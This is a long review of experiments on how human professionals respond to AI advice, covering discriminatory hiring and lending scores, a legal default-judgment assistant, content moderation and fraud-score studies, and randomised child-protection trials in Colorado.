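The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested professionals with an AI that took gender and nationality into account. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to play applicants. The applicants added numbers for five minutes, and they also received a loan of 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and chose how much to repay.

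The researchers then trained two kinds of model to predict the results. The generic AI used each applicant's age, education, income, interview score, gender and nationality, and it favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. The fair AI used the same information except gender and nationality. In the summer of 2023, the researchers asked 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking to look at 12 pairs of applicants and choose whom to hire or lend to. Some saw grades from the generic AI, some saw grades from the fair AI and some saw no AI grades. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. The researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

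The professionals followed the two AIs about equally often, but not very often. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps better than the other's, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), a summary by the Joint Research Centre, reports that human overseers were just as likely to follow an AI whether or not it was fair. Without the 55% figure, readers could easily mistake this for strong deference, but people who give little weight to either of two advisers will also follow both at similar rates.

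The AI's grades nevertheless changed reviewers' choices. Professionals without AI somewhat favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, and with the generic AI it became a preference for men. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians. A small influence can therefore matter over a large caseload. A shift of five percentage points would change 500 decisions in 10,000, even though a manager looking at any single reviewer would see them disagree with the software nearly half the time.

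Gaudeul and colleagues describe the low reliance as algorithm aversion. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), the full report on the same experiment, shows how much the professionals lost by not always following the AI. Applicants chosen by bankers without AI repaid 109 units on average, no better than applicants chosen at random. Bankers with the generic AI received about the same, 110, but would have received 120 by always following it. With the fair AI, they received 107 and would have received 115. Recruiters also did not gain significantly from seeing either AI.

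The word "aversion" describes recruiters' response to the fair AI better than their response to the generic one. A recruiter who overrides the generic AI because its recommendation counts against women may be giving up some accuracy to treat applicants properly. The size of the missed gain is also uncertain. The training data and the applicant pairs came from the same 528 people, so the models would probably have done less well on new applicants.

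The experiment gives mixed evidence on selective adherence. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that professionals followed the generic AI more often when its preferences matched their own. But they also found that professionals' stated preferences about gender and nationality influenced their choices about as much with either AI as without one. The simplest reading of the second result is that a reviewer's prejudice and the AI's bias add together. If a reviewer and the AI both prefer men, both biases work against women, even if the reviewer does not give the advice extra weight for agreeing with him.

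In follow-up interviews and workshops, 13 of the professionals discussed how they made such decisions. They saw their role as representing their employer and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. These volunteers may not be typical of the whole group, but their answers suggest that reviewers who see themselves as representing their employer may notice an unfair recommendation and still not regard correcting it as their job.

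### Relying on an AI's real mistakes

The professionals in that experiment had almost no way of judging who would be good at sums. In a 2026 experiment on default judgments, a careful reader could find the answer in the file. Courts issue these rulings for the plaintiff when the defendant has not responded. In Los Angeles, debt-collection companies request up to 30,000 a year, and court attorneys spend an average of about four minutes checking each request against more than a dozen legal requirements.

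*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that the researchers built from a large language model. It recommends whether each requirement is satisfied and cites the passages behind its answer. The researchers gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training, then 12 real cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. A randomly chosen group saw the assistant's recommendations. The researchers compared all the students' answers with the majority verdict of three trained annotators.

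Students using the assistant were right 5.3 percentage points more often than students without it, and took about a quarter less time per requirement. Each group made 1,428 decisions, covering seven grouped requirements in each of 204 case reviews. The published accuracy rates imply roughly 165 errors by the students without the assistant, 104 by the assistant alone and 90 by the students using it.

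The experiment measured reliance on wrong output using the assistant's own mistakes rather than planted errors. The researchers counted how often students accepted a mistake where unassisted students had answered correctly. Unlike the Dutch design, this separates errors that the software caused from errors that people would have made anyway. Some students relied on wrong recommendations, and this happened for most of the requirements, but they caught the majority of the mistakes. Since they accepted fewer than half of the assistant's 104 or so errors, at least a third of their own errors must have come from rejecting correct recommendations.

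Using real mistakes made the experiment more realistic, but it left only about 100 wrong recommendations across seven requirements, so the figures for any single requirement are very uncertain. The assistant's errors may also have been easier to spot than a fraud model's false positives, because each recommendation came with a quotation that the student could check. A reviewer given a fraud score of 870 has nothing similar to check. The students also had more than twice as long per case as court staff and used the system for only one session. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study in the court itself.

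The students with the assistant were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, though the difference was not statistically significant. This result is unusual, because both of Vaccaro and colleagues' reviews found that human-AI combinations fell short on average. The 2024 review, which covered 106 experiments, found losses in decision tasks in particular. Combinations tended to gain when people were better than the AI on their own and to lose when the AI was better. The Joint Research Centre's result fits this pattern, since the AI was better than the professionals and they lost most of its advantage by overriding it. In Los Angeles the assistant was also better than unassisted students, but students using it did at least as well as the assistant alone. A likely reason is that they could verify a cited answer faster than they could find it themselves,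 which gave them a reliable way to tell good recommendations from bad ones.

### Do paid online participants behave like officials?

Many experiments on AI advice recruit people who complete short online tasks for small payments. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, looked at whether this practice could explain why some researchers find automation bias and others don't. They count nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the studies that found it used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Two used people with relevant expertise on tasks unlike their own work. Three used experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of it. The four studies that found no automation bias also used experts on realistic tasks.

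Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that people do the minimum when they have no reason to check recommendations properly. An online worker paid a fixed amount per task earns more by agreeing quickly. The pattern is plausible, but the survey can't establish the cause. Its three groups add up to ten studies instead of nine, and it counts studies without comparing the size of their effects. Most of the studies that found automation bias also asked people to predict the future, which is harder than checking a fact and may itself increase reliance. Only 12 of the 41 papers in the survey's overview tested the experts the system was intended for.

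Other experiments had broadly similar results. The West Point cadets followed incorrect advice less often than the American public did, and the Dutch civil servants followed the algorithm less than half as often as the Dutch public. The scandal makes the Dutch comparison hard to interpret, and the cadets were judging military questions, which they probably knew more about. Expertise also seems to help only when it suits the task. The recruiters' and bankers' years of professional experience did not help them predict who would repay an experimental loan.

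So experiments with paid online participants probably exaggerate how readily an attentive official would accept a wrong flag. They may better predict how an official with no time to be attentive would respond. Like the online participants, a caseworker with a long queue and a target for closing cases gains from agreeing quickly, whereas the experts in these experiments mostly had time to read. Ziadeh and Knoche also cite research in which people relied on an AI more when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view. Most of the systems they reviewed show the recommendation first, as does any queue where reviewers open a case because it was flagged.

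## Experiments with content moderators and fraud analysts

Content moderators and card-fraud analysts work through long queues, often spending less than a minute on a case. A few researchers have tested these professionals, and others have given similar tasks to paid online participants, known as crowdworkers.

### Mistakes without software

In *It's Trying Too Hard to Look Real*, Mink, Wei and colleagues (2024) asked 695 people in the United States to moderate LinkedIn profiles. After five practice profiles, each person rated how far they agreed that a computer had generated each of 18 more. No software gave them a score or label. Every profile belonged to a real person, yet participants judged 40.8% of them to be artificial.

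Platform moderators probably accuse real people less often than the participants in this experiment did. The researchers wanted to study wrong accusations, so they showed only real profiles and led participants to expect fakes. Fewer than one in five participants had ever worked as a moderator, although experience made no significant difference to the ratings. Because there were no fakes, the experiment also can't show how well people tell fake profiles from real ones. It is most informative about reviewers who expect to find violations and are given a batch of wrong flags.

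The mistakes varied with the race and gender of the person in the profile. When participants saw only a photo and first name, they judged 28.4% of Black women's profiles artificial, compared with 34.3% for Black men, 41.9% for white women and 43.6% for white men. They were also less suspicious of people of their own race and gender. Some reasoned that AI draws Black faces and hair badly, so a convincing photo of a Black woman had to be real. Others relied on stereotypes, and one doubted a profile because they had met few Black men named Adam. Some participants treated a grammatical mistake as proof of a human author, while others thought it was a sign of a machine.

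When participants saw only the written part of the profile, they judged 43% to 45% of each group's profiles to be artificial, so the gaps between groups disappeared. Removing the photo and name made the judgements more equal but no more accurate.

### Explanations for professional moderators

Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, tested 25 experienced moderators from Snapchat. Each judged 2,400 short English posts, divided into three sets of 800. In one set, moderators saw only the post. Their individual accuracy on that set ranged from 73% to 92%, which is another measure of unassisted judgement, though a rough one. The researchers took the correct answers from a dataset labelled by crowdworkers, so a moderator who knew the policy better than they did could be marked wrong for a correct decision. Also, 90% of the posts broke the rules, so a moderator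 who marked every post as a violation would have scored 90%.

In another set, moderators saw each post with a generic explanation, which was the text of the rule the post supposedly broke. In the remaining set, they saw a structured explanation, which highlighted the relevant words and labelled them, for example as the target of an insult or a dehumanising comparison. Both explanations imply that the software classified the post as breaking a rule, so both work as flags.

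The researchers simulated the software. It gave the right verdict and explanation for 80% of posts and the right verdict with a wrong explanation for 10%. It flagged the remaining 10% even though they were harmless.

Structured explanations saved moderators 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the 18.14-second average, while generic explanations saved no time. Structured explanations made 36% of the moderators significantly faster and 12% slower. Everyone in the slower group had seen that format first, while still getting used to unfamiliar posts.

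Neither kind of explanation significantly changed accuracy, even on the harmless posts. The 25 moderators made about 2,000 decisions on harmless posts in each setting, so a strong tendency to follow false flags should have been visible. This is good evidence that experienced moderators can read an explanation and still reject it. In a survey afterwards, 60% said they used the structured explanations consistently, and some complained about the inaccurate ones, so they weren't simply ignoring them. Crowdworkers may be easier to mislead. Calabrese and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Wang and colleagues in which wrong explanations could persuade annotators to change their minds about whether a post was hateful.

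However, the simulated software was much better than what was available. The best published model that could produce structured explanations had an F1 score of 53%. F1 combines the share of real cases that a model finds with the share of its findings that are correct, and 100% is perfect. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports that, in every language studied, automatically moderating all tweets flagged as hateful would either catch a lot of harmless content or miss much of the hate speech. The models were better at ranking tweets, and about half of the hateful ones scored in the top 3.2%. A moderator working at the top of such a ranking might see mostly real violations, as the Snapchat moderators did, while one further down would see many more false flags. Calabrese and colleagues' result may not hold for the second moderator.

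### Choosing in advance where to trust the software

In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) recall running a version of their toxic-comment model on a Reddit forum. The moderators asked them to shut it down because it wrongly reported so many comments.

The researchers instead let people decide beforehand which of the model's flags to trust. They asked 240 crowdworkers to search a collection of comments for a keyword and look at the results. In most versions of the task, participants also saw the model's classifications and could write a rule accepting them for comments containing the keyword. Under such a rule, the system reported a comment only if it contained the keyword and the model classified it as toxic. The comparison group wrote ordinary keyword rules, which reported every comment containing the keyword.

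On Wikipedia comments, which resembled the model's training data, the combined rules were more precise than the model alone and beat the keyword rules. On Reddit comments, which differed from that data, they improved on the model alone but did not beat the keyword rules. So people could identify where the model was more reliable, but this was not enough to make up for a model poorly suited to the material.

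With this method, abusive comments that contain none of the chosen keywords never reach a moderator, and precision doesn't measure these misses. Because nobody reviewed comments one by one, the experiment also provides little evidence about how a moderator responds to a flag on a particular post.

### Suggestions that change the answer

The Snapchat moderators were applying a policy they knew well, but AI suggestions may have more influence when the categories leave room for interpretation. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) studied this in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* with 410 crowdworkers, who labelled excerpts from recorded community conversations. The task resembled moderation in that people read a short text and decided which categories from a written guide applied.

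The study mainly used 200 excerpts from New York discussions about health and vaccines, with 20 possible labels. Five people labelled each excerpt, and the researchers kept a label if at least three of them chose it. Some groups saw no suggestions, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1, both now old language models.

People took longer with GPT-4's suggestions, averaging 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt compared with 54 seconds without them. Part of the increase may have come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. People also reported more confidence in their answers when they had suggestions.

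Reviewers also gave very different answers when they saw GPT-4's suggestions. The majority chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had assigned when they worked without suggestions, and between 81% and 87% with them, depending on how the screen presented the suggestions. The number of excerpts with the label for people who based vaccine decisions on data rose from 4 to 19. A health department reading the results with suggestions would conclude that this motive was nearly five times as common, even though the conversations were the same.

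Schroeder and colleagues then tested the models against both sets of human labels. GPT-4's answers were the same in both tests, but its average F1 score was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. A platform that measures its classifier against moderators' decisions risks inflating the score in the same way if the moderators can see the classifier's flags.

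This doesn't prove that the suggestions made people's answers worse. With 20 labels to remember, people may miss some that fit, and GPT-4 could have reminded them. Unassisted annotators also had only low to medium agreement with one another, so their majority answer is an unreliable measure of which labels are correct. About 12% of answers to basic comprehension questions were wrong, with no significant difference between people who saw suggestions and those who didn't.

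Suggestions can also make decisions fairer in some respects and less fair in others. In *Power Echoes* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2026), 50 participants judged real disputes between customers and merchants on Dianping, a Chinese platform for reviewing local businesses. Participants without suggestions showed five biases in favour of the more powerful party. Suggestions that participants believed came from an AI reduced most of these biases but strengthened one and introduced another.

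The researchers wrote these suggestions themselves, using the judgements of real moderators, so the experiment shows how people respond to carefully prepared advice labelled as AI. They may respond differently to a real model's advice. The experiment is also small, and nobody knew for certain which side should win each dispute.

### Why agreement is a weak measure

Moderation teams commonly measure quality by checking whether two reviewers reach the same decision. This works reasonably well if the reviewers judge separately, but if both have seen the same AI suggestion, they may agree because it influenced them both.

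Suppose two moderators decide whether disputed posts break a rule. Each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree on 58% of posts, the 49% where both are right (0.7 × 0.7) plus the 9% where both are wrong (0.3 × 0.3). Now they receive suggestions from an AI that is also right 70% of the time and whose mistakes are unrelated to theirs. Each moderator accepts the suggestion on a random 60% of posts and judges the rest independently.

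| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each moderator | 70% | 70% |
| Agreement with the AI's answer | 58% | 83% |
| Agreement between two moderators | 58% | 73% |
| Accuracy of a majority vote of five | 84% | 73% |

Neither moderator has become more accurate, but they agree much more often, so a manager who looked only at agreement would see a large improvement. The majority vote of five moderators has become less accurate, because a wrong suggestion misleads several of them at once, while people working independently can outvote one another's mistakes. If the AI were right only 60% of the time, each moderator's accuracy would fall to 64%, but agreement between two moderators would still rise to 71%.

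The example assumes that every post has a correct answer. When a rule is disputed, the only check on a decision may be other people's opinions, which are little use if those people saw the same flag. A second AI may not help much either. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, Llama's labels matched GPT-4's better than either model's matched those of unassisted people, so the models may share an interpretation that people do not.

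Low agreement is also hard to interpret. Two moderators may disagree because one misread a post or because the rule permits both readings. In the second case, a software suggestion that gets everyone to choose the same reading makes decisions more consistent, which has some value to users. But the suggestion then determines how the rule is interpreted, and the agreement figures don't show that moderators ever disagreed.

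Researchers can learn more by deliberately including wrong suggestions and examining people's reasons as well as their answers. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) gives participants both correct and wrong AI help with reporting illegal content under the European Union's Digital Services Act, and measures whether they identify the right legal provision and how well they justify their choice. One version of the assistant presents arguments and evidence without recommending an answer.

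### Fraud analysts with a risk score

Fraud is easier to score than hate speech because an order either was or wasn't fraudulent. In two linked experiments, the same three professional analysts reviewed past orders from the online retailer described earlier, all with scores in the range it sends for human review.

Jesus, Bento and colleagues ran the first experiment, reported in *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021). The analysts reviewed 200 orders with the transaction data alone, 200 with the data and a model's score, and 300 with each of three kinds of explanation added. Each explanation listed the six details that had most affected the score, with those that raised it in red and those that lowered it in green. The researchers selected the orders so that half were fraudulent.

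Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with new orders and this queue's normal fraud rate of 15%. They increased the sample to 500 orders per condition and let analysts escalate orders, as they could at work. They also calculated the share of possible revenue the retailer would lose through wrong decisions.

| Experiment and measure | Data only | Data and score | Data, score and explanation |
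|---|---|---|---|
| Jesus and colleagues: accuracy | 62% | 51% | 57–60% |
| Jesus and colleagues: seconds per order | 60 | 45 | 43–50 |
| Amarasinghe and colleagues: accuracy | 77% | 82% | 81–83% |
| Amarasinghe and colleagues: seconds per order | 79 | 51 | 58–67 |
| Amarasinghe and colleagues: revenue lost | 9.5% | 8.9% | 9.7–11.6% |

The score made analysts faster in both experiments. In the first, it lowered their accuracy to about that of a coin toss, while in the second, analysts with the score were more accurate than those without it.

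The different fraud rates don't fully explain the reversal. If the analysts had made errors at the first experiment's rates in a queue with 15% fraud, their accuracy would have been about 77% without the score and 72% with it, so the score would still have looked harmful. The analysts may have behaved differently in an artificial queue with so much fraud. The reversal could also be due to chance, because the first comparison used only 200 orders on each side and the fall in accuracy was significant only at the 10% level (p = 0.08). The larger and more realistic experiment deserves more weight.

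### What faster decisions were worth

Most of the time saving in the second experiment depends on an assumption by Amarasinghe and colleagues, who added ten minutes for each order that an analyst escalated. Analysts escalated 5.9% of orders without the score and 2.2% with it, which accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved per order. The analysts themselves spent only about six seconds less on each order. Fewer escalations are a real saving for the company, but they also mean that fewer customers have their orders reviewed again by someone who might telephone them.

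Accuracy is a misleading measure in this queue as well. Because 85% of the orders were honest, an analyst who approved every order without reading it would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts in any condition. The revenue measure avoids this problem by assigning different costs to the two errors. It counts a missed fraud as three times the order's value and a wrongly blocked order as 0.8 times its value, to cover the chance of losing the sale and the customer's future business. At these costs, approving every order would lose about 13% of possible revenue if fraudulent and honest orders had the same average value. The analysts lost less than that in every condition.

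With these costs, the threshold is 0.8 / (0.8 + 3), so an analyst should block an order when the chance of fraud exceeds about 21%, compared with 80% in the earlier benefits example. The retailer's threshold is low because it counts the customer's trouble as a cost only when that trouble leads to lost business.

The fraud score probably helped honest customers, though it brought the retailer little measurable revenue. Analysts caught about half of the frauds with or without the score, but they wrongly blocked 12% of honest orders with it, compared with 18.7% without it. In a queue of 1,000 orders, that is about 57 fewer honest customers turned away. The retailer's loss formula gives most weight to missed fraud, so the loss fell by only 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

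### Explanations for fraud analysts

Explanations had less effect than the score. In the first experiment, analysts who saw explanations were somewhat more accurate than analysts who saw only the score. The difference was not statistically significant in the original results, although Amarasinghe and colleagues later described it as significant. In the repeat, none of the explanations improved accuracy or revenue, and two of the three significantly slowed the analysts down.

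Amarasinghe and colleagues also tested explanations that should have been useless. Some listed random details of the order, and others listed irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase. Analysts with these explanations performed about as well as those with genuine ones, even though they rated the quality of the useless ones much lower.

The genuine explanations did raise the analysts' confidence. They said they were sure of 12% of their decisions with the data alone, 24% with the score, and between 27% and 36% with a genuine explanation. An agency that asked its staff whether explanations helped could therefore get an encouraging answer even if the explanations didn't improve decisions. The explanations may also have done harm, since analysts caught 49% of frauds with the score alone and 38% to 41% when they also saw a genuine explanation. But each condition had only about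 75 frauds, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

In the first experiment, the analysts also agreed with each other more often when they saw explanations from a method called LIME, but they were not more accurate. All the analysts reviewed a shared set of orders in each condition. Any two of them agreed on an average of 77% of these orders with the data alone and 85% with LIME, while their overall accuracy was 62% with the data alone and 59% with LIME. The same detail appeared in about 90% of LIME's explanations, which may have led the analysts to interpret orders in the same way. The difference in agreement is uncertain because the shared sets were only about an eighth of each sample.

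In both experiments, the analysts worked first with the data alone, then with the score and finally with explanations, so some of the speed gained with the score could have come from practice. Three analysts are also too few to represent the profession, although no others were available for this work at the partner organisation.

In interviews after the second experiment, one analyst said they had stopped using explanations that did not make sense and worked faster as a result. Another checked explanations carefully against the data and expected to get faster as they came to trust the explanations. The analysts wanted to see how accurate an explanation had been on earlier orders, and said they regularly hear about their mistakes at work. The experiment gave them no such feedback, so it could not test whether analysts gradually learn when to pay attention to an explanation.

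## Randomised trials inside agencies

The fraud analysts in those experiments reviewed past orders, so no customer lost a purchase because of their mistakes. An agency can go further by randomly selecting the live cases in which staff see a score, which lets researchers compare what happens to the people involved. Two such trials took place in child protection in Colorado, where staff decide whether to send an investigator to a family rather than whether to pay a benefit. A third trial, in the state's unemployment insurance office, tested a drafting assistant on old claims.

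### A risk score for child protection teams

*Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes a trial in one of Colorado's largest counties. When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect, a team of about five social workers usually discusses the report the next weekday morning. The team hears the caller's account, looks up the family's history and talks until everyone agrees on a response. It sends an investigator in about 30% of cases. Families it decides not to investigate often never learn that anyone reported them.

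The software estimates how likely each child is to enter foster care within two years. The Centre for Social Data Analytics developed it and trained it on about 500,000 past records. It relies mostly on the household's previous contact with child protection and does not use race, ethnicity or the new allegation. If one child later entered foster care and another did not, the software would rate the first child as higher risk about 76% of the time.

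Teams saw a score from 1 to 20. A score of 20 represented the 5% of children at highest risk, according to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry. The chance of entering foster care was under 0.5% for a child who scored 1, 14% for a score of 15 and 48% for a score of 20. The tool displayed these percentages, but the teams appear to have discussed only the score. The tool never recommended an investigation, so the trial has no override rate.

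From November 2020 to March 2022, the software randomly assigned each household to one of two groups the first time it was reported and kept it there for any later reports. Teams could see the scores for only one group. The analysis covers 4,681 children. About 170 workers took part, and they handled both groups.

Looking at the score was voluntary, and workers were trained not to decide on the score alone. The teams' notes record a score for 73% of the children in the group with scores. Teams probably looked at scores for more children than that, because they could look at a score without writing it down. Grimon and Mills compared the full groups, including children whose scores nobody looked up, so their results show the effect of offering a score.

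### The effect on children's health

An agency's own later decisions are a poor measure of whether it chose the right families, so Grimon and Mills used statewide hospital records. They counted six kinds of visit that researchers associate with maltreatment, starting 30 days after a child entered the trial.

| Reason for hospital visit | Visits per 1,000 children without the score | Change with the score available | p-value |
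|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, urgent or trauma admission | 543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Injury | 166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 137 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Substance abuse or exposure | 79 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Diagnosed maltreatment | 12 | −16% | 0.585 |
| Assault or self-harm | 15 | −34% | 0.142 |

The February 2026 version of the paper reports a 21% fall in injury admissions, or about 34 fewer admissions per 1,000 children. Earlier versions reported a 29% fall. The published standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 43% to a rise of about 2%, so the score probably reduced injuries, but the size of the reduction is uncertain.

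None of the six changes is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. They all point the same way, but one visit can count in several rows, so they are not six independent pieces of evidence. The main result is a fall of 0.05 standard deviations in an index that averages all six (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills chose the six outcomes before the trial, but not the method of combining them. The number of visits in at least one of the six categories fell by 13% (p = 0.10).

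Much of the improvement came from children with the worst outcomes. Among children without the score, 1.5% were in the worst-affected 1% of the whole sample, compared with about 0.6% of children with it, a difference of about 20 children. Children in that worst-affected 1% were between 2.6 and 29 standard deviations above the average on the harm index. If the two groups were equal in size and those 20 children averaged six standard deviations, they would account for the entire 0.05 difference (20 × 6 / 2,340). Preventing the worst cases may be the most valuable thing such a tool can do, but the result depends heavily on a few families.

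Grimon and Mills also base their cost estimate on these 20 children. At $62,500 in public costs for each maltreated child, preventing 20 cases would save $1.25 million, compared with about $280,000 to develop and run the tool for two years. They acknowledge that many of the children may already have been maltreated, which would make the saving smaller.

Other measures did not clearly improve. The number of children entering foster care did not change significantly, although the trial had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a 15% change. New reports about the same children fell by 5%, a drop that could easily be due to chance. Grimon and Mills find the result for reports more surprising than the one for foster care, and suggest that reports are an unreliable measure because they depend on who happens to see the child.

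The analysis also left out about a third of the randomised children. Some had a sibling already in the trial, and others lost their original group assignment because of a software error. The two groups that remained were similar in recorded characteristics, including earlier hospital visits, so the exclusions probably did not create the result. This is still the only one of the three trials with good evidence that a score changed what happened to people, and it needs repeating elsewhere.

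### Better choices at the same score

The share of children that teams investigated hardly varied with the score, whether or not the teams could see it, and the total number of investigations did not rise. The result therefore can't be explained by teams sending more investigators to families with high scores.

Grimon and Mills give several reasons why a useful score might not have this effect. State law requires an investigation for some allegations even if the family has no history, and rules one out if the new allegation does not amount to abuse or neglect. The agency also knew many of the high-scoring families already. Thirty percent of children with a score of 20 had been through an investigation in the previous year, so another might have added little.

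Outcomes can still improve if teams choose better among children with similar scores. Suppose ten children score 18, four of them are in danger, and a team can investigate three. The team investigates three high-scoring children with or without the score, but it chooses one who is in danger without the score and two with it.

One test of this is how much harm came to the children whom the teams did not investigate. Random assignment should have made the groups with and without scores equally at risk initially, and the agency left these children alone. If they came to less harm in the group with scores, the teams there must have been better at recognising who was safe. The harm index for these children was 0.06 standard deviations lower in the group with scores, though the difference is significant only at the 10% level.

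Among the children the agency investigated, investigators found injuries in 6% of those without scores and about 11% of those with them. Investigators did not normally learn the score, so it is unlikely to have made them search harder. This is fairly persuasive evidence that teams with the score sent investigators to children in greater danger.

How the score helped is less clear. The 20-point score summarises the family's past, and workers could already look up nearly all the same information. Grimon and Mills think the summary let teams pay more attention to what the new allegation meant in light of that past. When scores were available, notes were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and 4.3 points more likely to contain words about time, such as "new" or "prior". But a model that used the topics in the notes to predict whether a team had seen a score did only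 slightly better than chance.

Nearly all the benefit was in complicated cases, such as those where the team's notes contained a question mark or a word like "unclear". This fits the idea that the score saved teams effort when they had little to spare. But Grimon and Mills say they cannot rule out a simpler explanation, that seeing any number on the screen reminded teams to consider the family's history.

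They also suggest that workers considered both how much danger the child was in and how much another investigation would help. If so, these reviewers were weighing consequences of their decision that the score did not reflect. But the evidence is indirect, because legal rules or details of the allegation could produce the same pattern of decisions.

Staff consulted the tool in most cases, and the children did better. But an auditor who looked only at whether high scores led to investigations would probably have concluded that staff were ignoring it.

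### Comparing the teams with the score alone

No group of children had their cases decided by the algorithm alone, because state law did not allow it. Grimon and Mills therefore had to estimate what would have happened if the county had simply investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They applied this rule to the children whose scores the teams could not see, and compared its choices with what the teams had done:

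- If the rule and the team would have made the same choice, the hospital records already show the outcome.
- If the team investigated a child but the rule would not have, they assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the investigation.
- If the rule would have investigated a child but the team did not, they assumed that an investigation would have reduced harm, and tried a range of sizes for this effect.

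The second assumption favours the algorithm, because it means the rule can never hurt a child by leaving out someone the team visited. Even so, unless investigations had implausibly large benefits, children did slightly better with the teams that had scores than under the rule, though the difference was not statistically significant.

Matching a deliberately generous version of the algorithm is a better result than it sounds, since a realistic version would probably do worse. But the paper's abstract states that people with the tool would outperform automation, which is too strong a claim about children's health because the comparison depends on a guess about how much investigations help, which the trial did not measure.

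The model in this comparison also did not use the new allegation. If a teacher reports that a child from a family with no history has a broken arm and a frightening explanation for it, the score stays low. The teams had that information, and a model that also used it might have narrowed the gap or done better than the teams. The result therefore supports giving people a score when they have important information that the software lacks. A benefits agency whose reviewers see only the data behind the flag should not expect the same gain. The same may be true of an agency whose reviewers work alone, since the members of these teams had to persuade one another before acting.

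Grimon and Mills also examined a smaller change, a rule that staff must investigate every child with the top score of 20. When teams could not see the scores, the children with a 20 whom they did not investigate went on to have a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above average, so such a rule might have prevented a good deal of harm. When teams could see the scores, the figure was only 0.1, apparently because they found most of the high-scoring children in serious danger without the rule. This difference, too, is significant only at the 10% level (p = 0.070).

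### Uncertain effects on inequality

Without the score, Black children, Hispanic children, low-income children and girls all had worse hospital outcomes than other children. These gaps were 50% to 80% smaller with the score, but none of the reductions is statistically distinguishable from zero. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant result for the four groups together, which Grimon and Mills have since traced to a problem with a statistical software command.

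The paper also includes a Bayesian analysis, which starts by treating every effect from a 200% reduction in the gap to a 200% increase as equally likely, then updates using the trial's results. The paper concludes that the score is unlikely to have widened the gaps by ethnicity, sex or income, but is more cautious about race because only 170 of the children were Black. The analysis is a reasonable summary of what the data suggest, but it adds no new data.

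The small number also affects the most striking result about investigations. Among children with below-median scores, teams that could not see the score were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than other children. Teams that could see it investigated both groups at similar rates, perhaps because a low score gave them reason to question their first impression of a family.

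However, the smallest group in this comparison contained about 23 children. The team makes one decision for all the children in a household, and each report in the trial covered 1.65 children on average, so the group represents only about 14 decisions. Across all Black children, the investigation rate fell by 13 percentage points, but this estimate is imprecise. Grimon and Mills found no sign that low-scoring Black children came to more harm as a result, though they could not have detected a moderate increase among so few children.

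The estimates of which children an algorithm would investigate are more reliable, because they depend only on the ranking of scores. An algorithm working alone would have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than teams working without the algorithm did. This would have happened even though the model excludes race and ethnicity, probably because families' past contact with child protection already differs between groups.

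### The earlier trial in Douglas County

Another Colorado county, Douglas, had already tested a similar tool from the same developers. The Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aide* describes a year-long randomised trial that began in February 2019. The tool scored each report of suspected maltreatment from 1 to 20, drawing partly on records of eligibility for public welfare, and staff could use the score in deciding whether to investigate.

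Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman evaluated the trial in a 2022 paper. According to Grimon and Mills's summary of that paper, teams with the score spent slightly less time discussing each report, and how often they investigated changed somewhat. Fitzpatrick and her colleagues could not tell whether children came to less harm afterwards. Transcripts of the county's meetings are a better source on how workers talked about the score.

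The researchers could not measure later harm partly because they randomised teams and days instead of families. Most reports concerned families who had been reported before, and a family first discussed without the score might be discussed with it after another report. If half the meetings had the score, a family reported twice would have a 75% chance of being discussed with it at least once, and a family reported three times would have an 87.5% chance.

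This design works well for studying a single meeting, because the team either had the score that day or did not, but it is poorly suited to measuring hospital visits a year later. By then, most repeatedly reported families in both groups would have had a discussion with the score, which would shrink any difference between the groups even if the tool worked. The pandemic caused further disruption. Even with stable groups and 4,681 children, Grimon and Mills could only just detect a 21% fall in injury admissions. The Douglas County trial therefore had little chance of finding a similar effect, and its lack of a result on harm is not evidence that the tool failed.

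### A drafting assistant for unemployment claims

The third trial involved unemployment insurance claims, and nobody in it was suspected of fraud. This insurance pays people who lose their job through no fault of their own, and an official called an adjudicator decides who qualifies. If a claimant says she quit because her workplace was unsafe and her employer disagrees, the adjudicator has to send both of them questions before deciding.

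Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, tested whether AI could help adjudicators write good questions, a skill also needed to review a fraud flag properly. They did not test whether an adjudicator would believe a wrong accusation.

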